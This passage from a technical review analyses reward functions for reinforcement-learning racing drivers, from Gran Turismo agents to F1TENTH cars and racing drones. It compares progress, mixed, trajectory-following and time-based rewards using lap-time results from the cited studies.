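Every completed lap of a 4,000 m track therefore earns 4,000, whether it takes 76 seconds or ten minutes. This is an improvement on the centreline reward, under which the slower lap earned more. But if the episode ends at the finish line and rewards are not discounted, the car still has no incentive to drive fast. As under the centreline reward, it even has an incentive to drive slowly, because doing so lowers the risk of a crash, which would forfeit the remaining reward.

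The time pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as discounting, a fixed time window, or an explicit penalty for each step. The table compares two laps of a 4,000 m track, each at a steady pace with ten steps a second.

| How the car earns its return | 76-second lap | 82-second lap |
|---|---|---|
| One lap, γ = 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| One lap, γ = 0.9999 | 3,852 | 3,841 |
| One lap, γ = 0.999 | 2,803 | 2,730 |
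| One lap, γ = 0.98 | 263 | 244 |
| 100 seconds of driving, γ = 1 | 5,263 | 4,878 |
| One lap, γ = 1, with a charge of 1 per step | 3,240 | 3,180 |

Discounting favours the faster car because it receives the reward for each metre sooner. At γ = 0.98, the finish line is so far away that it hardly affects the return, which is about fifty times the reward per step. The return is therefore proportional to speed, and the faster car's return is 7.9% higher. At γ = 0.9999, it is only 0.3% higher. So if episodes end at the finish line, raising the discount factor to give later rewards more weight also weakens the incentive to drive fast.

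A fixed time window stops every attempt after the same number of seconds, wherever the car is. The undiscounted return is then the distance covered in that time. One flaw is that the car loses no reward by reaching a hairpin far too fast just as the window closes. The window also creates time pressure only if the training algorithm counts no reward after it closes. Ilie and colleagues' algorithm adds an estimate of that later reward, so in their set-up the time pressure has to come from the discount.

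With a penalty of *c* per step, a completed lap has a return of L − cN. The number of steps N is proportional to lap time, so ranking completed laps by return also ranks them by lap time. Early in training, however, the penalty can make it better for a slow car to leave the track and end the episode. With a penalty of 1 and ten steps a second, a car slower than 10 m/s loses reward by driving on, so leaving is better unless it carries a penalty larger than that loss. In a fixed time window, the step penalty makes no difference because it subtracts the same total from every attempt.

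### Gran Turismo Sport

Fuchs and colleagues used a progress reward, discounting and a fixed window to train drivers for *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic racing game. Four PlayStation 4 consoles each simulated twenty cars, and each attempt lasted 100 seconds. The cars started at 100 km/h from positions spread evenly around the track, so they practised every corner even early in training. Training took days because the consoles could only run in real time.

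Of the three settings, A and B shared a track but used different cars, an Audi TT Cup in A and a slower Mazda Demio in B. Setting C used the Audi on a harder track with long straights and very tight turns. The human times come from past online time trials.

| Setting | Learned driver | Fastest player | Median player | Built-in driver | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.913 s | 76.062 s | 82.300 s | 86.899 s | 52,303 |
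| B | 99.408 s | 99.445 s | 107.259 s | 112.075 s | 28,083 |
| C | 126.701 s | 127.319 s | 133.980 s | 134.252 s | 52,335 |

In setting A, three separate training runs took between 56 and 73 hours to beat the fastest player's lap, after an average of nearly a million kilometres of simulated driving. Over ten consecutive laps, the trained policy's times had a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, compared with 480 milliseconds for a top-1% human driver invited to the study. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers prevented the policy from moving the wheel and pedals faster than a person can, and found that this limit made little difference to lap times.

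With this reward, the learned driver could find the out-in-out line for itself. In the right-angled corner worked through earlier, progress on the widest arc dips just before the bend and peaks less than a second later at the inner edge. A learner that takes the next few seconds into account will accept the dip to reach the peak. A position reward would have penalised the car for the whole manoeuvre.

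### How far ahead the car benefits from planning

A common rule of thumb is that 1/(1 − γ) steps matter to the learner, because the weights γ⁰, γ¹, γ² and so on add up to that number. Fuchs and colleagues used γ = 0.98 for the Mazda, which gives 50 steps, or five seconds at the ten decisions a second they used in training. Progress ten seconds ahead has a weight of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13. For the Audi they used 0.982, which gives 5.6 seconds and a weight of 0.16 for progress ten seconds ahead.

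Because the horizon was so short, the 100-second window barely affected the return from the start of an attempt, and the time pressure came from the discount instead.

Discounting also makes the reward undervalue braking, and more so the longer the benefit takes to arrive. Suppose a car loses one metre of progress by braking. If it later regains that metre and is travelling at the same speed as a car that never braked, it has lost no lap time. Under γ = 0.98, however, making up for the lost metre in discounted reward requires a gain of 2.7 m if the gain comes five seconds later, and 7.5 m if it comes after ten.

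Braking to get round a corner usually brings a quick benefit, because a car that fails to slow down soon hits something. In setting C the learned driver began to slow about 100 m before the hairpin, which is two seconds away at 180 km/h. But when a driver enters a bend slowly in order to accelerate earlier on the way out, the benefit is spread along the whole of the next straight, and on a long straight much of it falls outside a five-second horizon.

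According to Fuchs and colleagues, a low discount factor makes it easy to connect each reward with the action that caused it but introduces a bias towards the short term, while a high one brings the return closer to lap time. The claim about high discount factors holds in their set-up, where each attempt runs for 100 seconds regardless of the finish line. It would fail if the episode ended after one lap, because the return would then approach the fixed sum L as γ approached 1.

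GT Sophy, a later driver from the same line of research, learned with a longer horizon. Sony AI built it for races against people as well as time trials. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version's discount factor as 0.9896. At ten decisions a second, that is a horizon of 9.6 seconds, nearly double the earlier car's, and progress ten seconds ahead has a weight of 0.35. Giving up a metre now is therefore worthwhile only if it gains at least 2.8 m ten seconds later, compared with 7.5 m for the earlier car.

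### Grinding along the wall

Fuchs and colleagues saw the bias against braking in training. With progress as the only reward, their cars ground along the walls in sharp curves instead of braking. The wall turned the car, which kept gaining distance along the centreline. Scraping also slows a car, but braking reduces progress immediately.

The natural remedy is to penalise the car for touching the wall. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for each step of contact, but this failed. Depending on its size, the penalty either had no effect on the car's driving or made the car brake fully and stand still to avoid any risk of touching a wall.

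They then made the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed:

rₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁ − 0.0005 v² while the car touches a wall

The justification is physical, since v² is proportional to kinetic energy and a harder impact reduces the car's ability to accelerate by more. This form also works better arithmetically. If the reward counts metres and speeds are in metres per second, a car scraping along at 50 m/s gains 5 per step and loses 1.25, while one scraping along at 10 m/s gains 1 and loses 0.05. A fixed penalty of 1.25 would leave the fast car with a net reward of 3.75 per step and the slow one with −0.25, so the slow car would get more reward by stopping.

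Under the squared penalty, a car that slows down before an impact always loses less reward, so it can learn from even weak braking. Driving slowly enough also always earns more than standing still, whatever the coefficient, because v² shrinks much faster than progress does as speed falls. The record laps in the table above all came from cars trained with this penalty.

Two later studies suggest that braking remains the hard part of learning from progress. Bári and Palkovics (2025), in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, trained a car from camera images in the open-source simulator TORCS, mainly on progress. It needed about 10 million steps to complete its first lap, and spent roughly 4 million of them stuck at the first hairpin before it learned to brake. The discount may explain only part of this delay, because a car that has so far been rewarded for pressing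 the throttle also has to discover a different action. The same car was also held up for about 2 million steps at its first left-hand bends.

Their later paper, *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar*, reports a similar imbalance late in training. The car completed laps after about 15 million steps, but it needed 230 million to finish reliably with the policy's random exploration switched off, and a further 600 million to gain about two seconds. Small improvements in lap time barely change the reward. Cutting a tenth of a second from a 76-second lap of a 4,000 m track adds 7 mm of progress per step to the more than 5 m the car already covers.

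### GT Sophy and the drivers that followed

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) introduced GT Sophy. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) places it directly after Fuchs and colleagues' driver in the field's development and describes it as the one that excelled both alone on the track and against opponents.

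The reward is still progress along the centreline, measured every tenth of a second, with other terms added to it. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* explains that the terms let the driver weigh speed against the rules without exploiting loopholes, and gives cutting corners as an example. Ma and colleagues list the terms in the version they used as a baseline in the newer game *Gran Turismo 7*:

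| Term | What it pays or charges for | Applies in a time trial |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the centreline | Yes |
| Off-course penalty | The longest time any one tyre spent off the course since the last step | Yes |
| Wall penalty | Hitting the wall | Yes |
| Steering-change cost | The size of each change in steering angle | Yes |
| Steering-history cost | Many changes of steering direction in a short time | Yes |
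| Collision penalties | Any contact with another car, plus a charge that grows with the square of the speed difference if the driver is at fault | No |
| Passing reward | Places gained from nearby opponents, less places lost | No |

Most of the added complexity comes from having other cars on the track. Ma and colleagues remark that the goal was easy to turn into a reward when each car drove alone, and that the formulas grew as researchers tried to capture the subtleties of racing etiquette. Even so, five of the seven entries apply to a car driving alone.

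Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, give formulas for the five time-trial reward terms in their own driver. The off-course penalty multiplies the time that at least three tyres have spent outside the track limits by the car's speed. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the car loses a fixed amount of reward for every metre it drives off the track, which can be compared directly with the reward for the progress it gains by doing so. The wall penalty has the same form. Its stated purpose is to stop the car from using walls to change direction quickly, as the earlier cars had learned to do.

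One of the two steering terms penalises the size of each steering change, and the other penalises turning the wheel one way and then sharply back. Neither is part of the definition of a fast lap. If their weights are too high, they could discourage a correction that would save time, so the designer has to keep them small enough that progress dominates the reward.

The driver received only a 64 by 64 pixel view of the road and on-board measurements such as speed and acceleration. It learned to drive without access to the centreline, which the simulator used to compute the reward. The *critic*, a second network that estimates future returns during training and plays no part in the driving afterwards, also used the centreline.

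Vasco and colleagues tested their driver in three time trials, each with lap times from more than 130,000 players. They trained the driver five times for each trial and timed 500 laps. It beat the fastest player in 94.0% of laps at Monza, 99.8% on a Tokyo expressway and all of them at Spa. In one chicane at Monza, its loss of speed was only 16.5% of the fastest player's, which gained it 0.24 seconds. It was slower than the player elsewhere on the lap, but its total lap time was shorter.

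Progress is still the usual starting point for reward design. When Ma and colleagues had a language model write 200 reward functions for *Gran Turismo 7*, every one contained a term for forward progress, while 15.5% had a bonus for crossing the finish line.

### Rewards built on time itself

A few designers have based the reward on time instead of distance. Bári and Palkovics took their idea from a racing driver's dashboard display, which shows how much sooner or later the car has reached the current point on the track than it did on a reference lap, usually the driver's best. If the figure improves through a corner, the driver has found a better way to take it.

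To turn the display into a reward, let t_ref(s) be the time the reference lap took to reach *s*, and let Δt be the length of a step. The time gained during one step is

rₜ = t_ref(sₜ) − t_ref(sₜ₋₁) − Δt

Without discounting, these rewards add up over a lap to the reference lap time minus the car's own. Unlike the progress reward, they therefore include the true objective, lap time, in their sum, while still giving the car feedback at every step.

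Bári and Palkovics then simplify the reward by assuming that the reference lap follows the centreline at a constant speed V, which turns the first two terms into (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)/V. They conclude that the reward reduces to the progress made in each step, which is the reward that Fuchs and colleagues used. Dividing by V changes only the scale, but the simplification also drops Δt, the penalty for each step. Without that penalty, the sum over a lap is again the same for every lap time.

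Dropping the term matters here because the episode ends when the car finishes the lap. It would make no difference if every attempt had the same number of steps. Without the term, any incentive to go faster has to come from discounting, helped by a finishing bonus that is worth more the sooner it arrives and a rule that ends the episode with a penalty if the car makes too little progress. These were evidently enough, because the car matched a professional driver's lap times after about a billion steps.

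Using a real lap as the reference would also change how much each metre is worth. A metre that the reference car covered at 12.5 m/s would be worth 0.08 seconds, and one covered at 50 m/s would be worth 0.02, so the car would earn four times as much per metre in the slow corner as on the straight. A car that matched the reference would earn zero everywhere, and any gain or loss would show up where it happened. Plain progress gives a high reward on every straight and a low one in every corner, so the learner first has to work out what is normal for each part of the track. This is a good argument for the original idea, but Bári and Palkovics trained their car on the constant-speed version, so their results do not test it.

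Lap time can serve directly as the reward when each decision covers a whole lap. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to plan a Formula 1 race. Once per lap, the policy chooses how much fuel and battery energy to use and whether to stop for new tyres. The reward is a constant minus the lap time, with no discounting (γ = 1). Every race has the same number of laps, so the constant adds the same amount to every return, and maximising the return minimises the race time.

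A conventional optimiser using the same model of the race gave the best possible time, and the learned policy came within about 5 seconds of it over an hour and a half, a gap of less than 0.1%. That is a strong result for a reward with no proxy, but the policy does not steer the car. The model assumes that the driving within each lap is already as fast as possible, which removes the problem that makes lap time so hard to learn from.

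For a car that has to steer, the reward can include a finishing bonus based on lap time. Zhao and colleagues set this bonus for their drifting car at 100,000 × e^(−0.2 × (T − T*)), where T is the car's lap time and T* is the time of the fastest lap their planner could find in advance. They add it to rewards for following the planned speed, position and angles. Over 20 test laps, the car trained with end rewards had more consistent lap times and strayed less to the side than the car trained without them.

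The bonus gives the strongest incentive to cars that are already quick. One extra second reduces it by about 18,100 for a car that matches the plan, but by only about 2,450 for a car already ten seconds slower. The tracking rewards are worth up to 120 for each additional step, so before discounting, about twenty more well-driven steps would cancel the smaller loss. Discounting also weakens the bonus, since with γ = 0.995 a bonus five hundred steps away counts for 8% of its value.

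### How closely progress follows lap time

The lap records are the best evidence that the progress reward and lap time agree closely. In the three *Gran Turismo Sport* settings, the cars trained on progress beat the fastest of tens of thousands of players by 0.04% to 0.5%. The result also held after an update changed the Audi's handling. Fuchs and colleagues trained a new driver for five days, and it lapped in 74.686 seconds, against 74.775 for the fastest of 71,005 players under the new physics.

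But a human record is not the fastest possible lap, which nobody has computed for these cars. The records show that any time lost through the proxy was smaller than the time the best players lost through human error and imprecision, but not that it was zero. Measuring that loss would require training a car once on progress and once on time gained, with everything else unchanged. Neither Fuchs and colleagues nor Bári and Palkovics ran that comparison.

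The size of any loss should depend mostly on the discount horizon and the track. Where each corner leads quickly to the next, a five-second horizon covers nearly all the consequences of an action. The risk is greater where a slow corner opens onto a long straight. Yet the learned driver beat the human record by the largest margin in setting C, where the track has long straights and very tight turns. Human drivers may have found that track harder, as Fuchs and colleagues suggest, so the margin does not isolate the effect of the discount.

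A long discount horizon is of little use if the learner lacks the information to predict what will happen within it. The *Gran Turismo Sport* driver received the curvature of the road only up to 2.8 seconds ahead, about half its discount horizon. Vasco and colleagues varied how much of the road ahead their critic received. Performance became unreliable with two seconds, while four seconds worked slightly better than the six used in their main experiments.

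Progress also shares a drawback with lap time, because neither rewards a safety margin. A centreline reward does build in some room for error. An expert player who studied the *Gran Turismo Sport* driver thought its line was humanly possible, but expected to hit the wall in 999 of 1,000 attempts at it. When the researchers delayed the trained driver's reactions by 0.1 seconds, it braked too late for the sharpest corner, touched the wall and lost 1.4 seconds. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, it lost more than six seconds.

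The car also learns to use whatever the simulator allows. In *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar*, the trained car spun its inside front wheel heavily on the way out of a hairpin. On a real car that would overheat and wear the tyre, but the simulator, TORCS, models neither effect. The car also avoided the inside edge of that hairpin, where human players report bumps. Its line differed from the textbook one but may well be faster in the simulator. The progress reward allowed both behaviours, but only the second would be likely to help a real car.

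## Mixing speed with position, and replacing the centreline by a better line

Many designers combine speed and position in one formula, the *mixed reward*. At each time step the car earns

r = β₁ v cos θ − β₂ |d|

The first term is the car's speed in the direction of the reference line, multiplied by a weight β₁. It grows when the car speeds up and shrinks when the car points across the track. The second term is a penalty equal to the car's distance from the line, multiplied by a weight β₂. In 2021, Evans and colleagues described variations on this formula as the most common reward for training racing agents.

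The reward here uses the line both to measure the car's position and as a path for it to follow. The distance term guides how the car drives. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) class rewards for staying near the lane centre as reward shaping.

The speed term resembles progress but omits the division by 1 − κd, so it does not reward a car for taking the shorter way round the inside of a bend. In the right-angled corner from the first section, a car on the widest arc drives 65.5 m in the direction of the track, while one on the centreline drives 70.0 m. If the episode ends at the finish line and there is no discounting, the centreline car collects more reward from this corner even when β₂ is zero. As with the progress reward, only discounting or a fixed time window gives the car a reason to hurry. In both cases the car is roughly maximising reward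 per second, so the comparison below uses that.

### How much speed a metre is worth

The ratio β₂/β₁ determines how much extra speed offsets each metre of distance from the centreline. With a ratio of 1 m/s per metre, a car 4 m from the centreline has to travel 4 m/s faster along the track to receive the same reward as a car on the centreline.

At the inner edge of the corner, the widest-arc car travels at 20.6 m/s and the centreline car at 14.0 m/s. At that point alone, the 6.6 m/s gain offsets the penalty for any ratio up to 1.65. But the racing line also takes the car to the outer edge of the road on the approach, where it loses reward for being 4 m off the centre and is not yet faster than the centreline car.

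Over the whole stretch, the widest-arc car averages 19.8 m/s along the track and is on average 2.6 m from the centreline. A centreline car that arrives and leaves at 20.6 m/s, braking and accelerating as hard as grip allows, averages 16.2 m/s. The table gives the average reward for each car, divided by β₁.

| β₂/β₁ | Centreline | Widest arc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
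| 1 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| 1.4 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 14.6 |

The wide arc is one second faster in every row, but the car earns more reward by staying in the middle when the ratio is above about 1.4, so the choice of weights determines whether the car uses the width of the road.

Scaling makes this decision hard to see. Evans and colleagues used weights of 0.04 for speed and 0.004 for distance, after dividing speed by the car's top speed and distance by the track's width. At the edge of the track, half a width from the centre, a car loses 0.002 per step, which it can recover by increasing its speed by 5% of its top speed. On a road 10 m wide, with a top speed of 50 m/s, the ratio of the penalty per metre to the reward per m/s would be 0.5, low enough for the wide arc to get a higher reward. With the same weights and road, the ratio would be 2 for a car with four times the top speed.

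### The rally car that kept to the middle

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant in which speed multiplies both terms:

R = v (cos α − d)

Here α is the heading error and d the distance from the middle of the road. A car pointing straight along the road at d = 0.2 needs 25% more speed to earn the same reward as one in the middle. Once d exceeds cos α, the bracket turns negative and the car loses more reward the faster it goes, so the reward encourages a car that has strayed to slow down.

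The car drove in *World Rally Championship 6*, a realistic rally game, and its network received only the view ahead and the current speed. It learned on 29.6 km of coastal, mountain and snow-covered road, starting each attempt at a random checkpoint. Jaritz and colleagues compared four rewards on one track:

- an earlier reward based only on speed and heading error
- their own, v(cos α − d)
- a version with a margin, which penalised distance only once the car was off the road
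- a smooth version, in which the penalty followed an S-shaped curve centred on the road's edge

With the first reward, cars slid along the guard rail, which runs parallel to the road, so they still pointed the right way. They averaged 106.3 km/h and 9.2 hits per kilometre, compared with 91.4 km/h and 2.3 hits per kilometre for cars trained with v(cos α − d). All three rewards with a distance term sharply reduced hits and sped up learning, though the margin version helped least. Jaritz and colleagues suspect that its flat stretch gives the training algorithm too little information.

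The distance term made the car safer but 14% slower. In their main experiment, they also observed that the car did not take the best racing trajectories, such as turning in towards the inside of a bend. They attribute this to the network not anticipating what was coming and to the car always trying to stay in the centre of the track, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The margin version could have helped, because it leaves the car free to use the whole road, but they give speeds only for the first two rewards.

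### Six rewards on one track

In 2021, Evans and colleagues asked whether it would help to replace the centreline with the minimum-curvature line, which usually gives a faster lap. They tested a progress reward and a mixed reward with each line, a reward that penalised steering, and the sparse reward described in the first section. The other five rewards also included the sparse reward's 1 for a finished lap and −1 for a crash.

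The car was a simulated F1/10th racer, a tenth of full size, on a simple track called Porto. The network received readings from ten range finders, the car's speed and steering, and the commands of a conventional path follower. The network trained for 100,000 steps, with three or four square obstacles placed at random in each episode. Evans and colleagues then timed the trained cars on an empty track and over 1,000 laps with obstacles.

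| Driver or reward | Empty track | With obstacles | Laps completed with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower alone | 7.2 s | – | – |
| Follow the Gap | – | 9.8 s | 84.0% |
| Sparse reward | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress, centreline | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress, minimum-curvature line | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Mixed, centreline | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Mixed, minimum-curvature line | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
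| Steering penalty | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

Follow the Gap is a conventional method that steers into the free space beside the nearest obstacle. The figures come from the paper's tables. Its text contradicts them in places, swapping the 9.5 and 9.6 second laps and attributing the 99.9% completion rate to a progress reward.

With the mixed reward, the better line saved 1.0 seconds on the empty track and 0.6 seconds with obstacles, but it also raised the failure rate from about 1 in 1,000 laps to 57 in 1,000. At those rates, a driver would complete three clean laps in a row 99.7% of the time with the centreline and 84% with the better line, so which is better depends on the contest format. With the progress reward, the better line added 1.1 seconds on the empty track and made almost no difference with obstacles.

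Evans and colleagues explain the first result by saying that the mixed reward trains the network to follow its reference line closely, so a faster line gives faster laps. The experiment's design is a second reason, because the network only corrected the steering of a path follower that was already heading for the minimum-curvature line. The network could therefore earn more under the centreline version by pulling the car away from that line, and more under the minimum-curvature version by leaving the path follower's steering unchanged.

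The progress reward has no distance term, so changing the line changes only how progress is measured. A complete lap earns 0.5 on either line, and the reward does not encourage the car to follow the better one. That explains why there was no benefit, but not why the car lost 1.1 seconds. Chance is a plausible cause, since the tables give one figure per reward with no spread across training runs. The mixed-reward car on the centreline was slightly faster with obstacles than without them, which suggests that differences of a tenth or two of a second mean little.

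Progress per step is velocity along the line multiplied by the length of the step, so the progress reward already takes account of velocity. Evans and colleagues suggest that the mixed reward did better overall because it includes velocity while progress covers only position, but the difference in size between the two rewards is a more plausible explanation. At top speed, a car receives as much reward in 12.5 steps under the mixed reward as in an entire lap under the progress reward. Size can matter even when it leaves the ranking of drives unchanged. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following*, Merton, Delamore and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated student racing car a constant reward for each step it stayed on the track. When they raised this reward from 1 to 100, the car needed 176 episodes to learn the track instead of 504.

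The results also come from a single track, and the network never chose the car's speed. On the empty track, the car was slower with each of the six networks than with the path follower alone. The networks had learned to keep away from the edges, so the car had to take the corners more tightly.

### Rewarding the car for copying a plan

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023), in *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the path follower and let the network choose both speed and steering from laser scans. The plan moved into the reward. At each step in training, a conventional planner computed the speed v_plan and steering angle δ_plan that would keep the car on the minimum-curvature line, and the car earned

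r = 1 − |v − v_plan| − |δ − δ_plan|

multiplied by 0.2 and never less than zero, with the usual 1 for finishing and −1 for crashing. They call this *trajectory-aided learning*. Once trained, the car needs neither the planner nor a map. The drawback is that the car earns the most by copying the plan exactly, so a manoeuvre that beats the plan earns less than one that matches it.

They trained five cars with this reward and five with a mixed reward on the centreline. On a scaled-down Spanish Grand Prix circuit with a top speed of 4 m/s, the mixed-reward cars finished every lap. At 8 m/s they finished none, while the trajectory-aided cars finished 40%. The gap at 6 m/s is less certain. In one experiment on this circuit, the mixed-reward cars finished 50% of laps and the trajectory-aided cars 60%, but in another the figures were under 25% and over 75%.

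When the mixed-reward cars did finish at the higher speeds, they were slightly faster than the trajectory-aided cars. They drove flat out nearly everywhere and slid through the corners at angles above 15 degrees and sometimes above 30. The simulator's tyre model is accurate only up to about 8 degrees, so those lap times depend on grip that a real car might not have. The trajectory-aided cars slowed for corners and slid by no more than about 10 degrees.

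*Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024) added the progress reward to the comparison. Each car trained for 50,000 steps, or about 33 minutes of driving at 25 decisions a second. By the end, the trajectory-aided cars completed about 90% of a lap on average, the mixed-reward cars 70% and the progress cars 50%. The progress reward may have done poorly because the training was short. The record-breaking cars in *Gran Turismo Sport* used the same kind of reward, but drove nearly a million kilometres in training.

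However, the trajectory-aided cars were much slower than the conventional planner they copied. The table gives mean lap times on four scaled-down Formula 1 circuits for the planner and for a trajectory-aided car trained on the British circuit.

| Circuit | Planner | Learned car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 16.79 s | 19.94 s | 19% |
| Spain | 35.92 s | 46.37 s | 29% |
| Britain | 31.24 s | 40.22 s | 29% |
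| Monaco | 28.08 s | 34.93 s | 24% |

The planner had an advantage because the simulator gave it the car's exact position, whereas the learned car relied on its laser scans. Still, anyone with a good map and an accurate position would have been better off using the planner directly.

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing*, keep the conventional controller, which steers towards a point some distance ahead on the minimum-curvature line. Their policy chooses only that distance, between 0.35 and 4 m. A long distance keeps the car stable on straights, and a short one stops it cutting corners. The reward combines speed and progress with penalties for collisions, stalling, sharp bends and abrupt changes. It also penalises departures from a hand-written rule for the distance, so part of it again rewards copying.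 On two tracks not used in training, the policy lapped in 33.16 and 46.05 seconds, faster than controllers with a fixed distance or a hand-written rule. It also coped with larger increases in the planned speeds.

A planned line can also give the policy information without being a target. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) uses one to describe the upcoming track to the policy and to measure progress, explicitly aiming to leave the policy more freedom than a penalty for deviating from the line would.

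### What a planned line assumes

A planner computes its line and speeds from a model of the car. If the real tyres have less grip than the model's, the planned cornering speeds are too high. *TC-Driver* (2022) tested this in simulation with 21 laps, each with a different tyre friction. A conventional controller that kept its original model failed to finish 8 of them. A network trained with a planned trajectory as a guide crashed on 3, and one trained without a trajectory crashed on 20. A plan based on the wrong friction was evidently still useful to a network that had learned to depart from it. The guided network was much slower, though, at 53.5 seconds a lap.

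The plan also assumes an empty road. In the 2021 experiment, a car that spent 50 steps half a track width from its line would have lost 0.1 in reward, compared with 1 for a crash, so the reward only slightly penalised going around an obstacle. The extra crashes on the minimum-curvature line more likely came from driving faster and closer to the edges, where there is less room to dodge.

Finally, these methods depend on the quality of the line. Nam and colleagues object that such methods do not improve the given trajectory during learning. A planner may also rule out the fastest technique. The car that Ilie and colleagues trained without a prescribed line learned to drift, which they describe as the time-optimal way through a corner on a slippery surface. A plan whose speeds keep the tyres within their grip would have discouraged drifting.

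In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to improve on the plan by using it in two stages. For the first 200,000 training steps, their full-size simulated car earns reward for being near the minimum-curvature line, pointing along it and matching its planned speed. For the last 50,000, the reward keeps the line but raises the target speed to the car's maximum. Training also penalises the car for rotating or sliding too much. On the Berlin Formula E circuit, the car averaged 53.9 seconds a lap, against 64.2 for a conventional controller and 62.4 for trajectory-aided learning. Switching to the higher target earlier made the final car slower.

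Without guidance from the line, the car lapped in 115.3 seconds. The comparison exaggerates the value of the guided reward, because Leng and colleagues also removed the line from the network's observations. The remaining reward was also weak. It rewarded every step on the track and added a bonus for speed, so at a steady pace and without discounting, the 115-second lap would earn about 20% more in total than a 54-second lap.

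Their simulator also makes it easier to beat the plan. The planner limited cornering acceleration to 12 m/s², but in the simulator the sideways force on a tyre keeps growing in proportion to its slip, whereas a real tyre's force levels off. When they removed the penalties for rotating and sliding, the car lapped in 46.1 seconds but exceeded the safe sliding angle about twice as often. Some of the time gained on the plan may therefore come from grip that real tyres would not supply. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their tyre model is simple and that they tested one car at one level of grip.

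### Targets that move with the car

A designer without a map can use targets that the car's sensors detect. In Formula SAE, a competition for student-built racing cars, blue cones mark the left side of the track and yellow cones the right. Merton and colleagues propose two rewards based on the midpoint between the furthest pair of cones in view.

In the simpler one, the reward at each step is a constant divided by the car's distance from the midpoint, up to a maximum. The midpoint moves forward as new cones come into view, so the car follows the centreline without anyone computing it. But the reward also depends on how far the car can see. A midpoint 5 m away gives twice the reward of one 10 m away, so a car may benefit from a position that hides the more distant cones.

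The other reward keeps the same target until the car reaches it, then gives a constant divided by the number of steps taken. Merton and colleagues intended this to link the reward to lap time, and it does so better than plain progress, because reaching every target sooner increases the undiscounted total for a lap. But a slower car can still receive more reward. A car that reaches two targets in 25 steps each receives 2/25, or 0.080 times the constant. One that takes 10 steps for the first and 45 for the second receives 0.122 times the constant, although it is 5 steps slower overall. The formula also includes a term for each step spent on the way to a target, which would reward slow driving if it were positive.

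Both rewards bring the car back to the middle of the track at every target. On a narrow student course this adds little time, but on a wider circuit it would rule out the out-in-out line unless passing near a target counted as reaching it. Merton and colleagues left both rewards for future work. The cars they trained drove at a constant 4 m/s, so their results provide no evidence about the effect on speed.

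### Following a path or heading for the next gate

The most thorough comparison between following a plan and pursuing the task directly comes from drone racing, where a pilot flies through a series of gates as quickly as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) tests three objectives and describes all of them as proxies for minimum time.

*Trajectory tracking* follows a plan that fixes where the drone should be at every moment. The fastest such plan takes hours to compute, so it must be computed before the flight. *Contouring control* fixes the path but not the timing. During the flight, a planner repeatedly optimises the next short stretch, maximising progress along the path minus a penalty for leaving it. This objective is the planning counterpart of the mixed reward. *Gate progress* uses no path. At each step the drone is rewarded for reducing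 its straight-line distance to the centre of the next gate, by the amount of the reduction minus a small penalty for rotating quickly. It also gains 10 for finishing and loses 10 for a collision.

Song and colleagues used conventional controllers for the first two objectives and a policy trained by reinforcement learning for the third. They flew each from 50 starting positions in two simulators, one with simple physics and one with realistic aerodynamics, and then on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate.

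| Conditions | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

When the planner's model was nearly right, following the plan gave the fastest laps. But a time-optimal plan uses all of the motors' power, leaving none to correct an error, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch. Earlier researchers had made both conventional methods reliable by slowing them down. Tracking a plan with reduced thrust took 6.12 seconds, and contouring control with weights tuned by an expert at the track took 5.8 seconds.

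These results could reflect the training method rather than the objective, so Song and colleagues ran two further tests. They first trained a policy to track the planned trajectory. It followed the plan less accurately than the conventional controller, and both failed in the realistic simulator, so learning alone did not solve the problem. They then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy for tracking and another for gate progress. In the realistic simulator, the tracking policy failed and the gate-progress policy got through every gate. They conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it "optimizes a better objective", not because it is a better optimiser.

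One source of that robustness may be the formula for gate progress. Without discounting and the rotation penalty, the rewards between one gate and the next add up to the drone's starting distance from the next gate's centre minus its distance from that centre as it passes through. Passing 30 cm off centre therefore lowers the total by 0.3, whatever the drone's speed. Like the centreline rewards, gate progress favours the middle, but only at the gates, so the drone can take any route between them. In the tests, the gate-progress policy flew closer to the gate centres, leaving more room at the edges.

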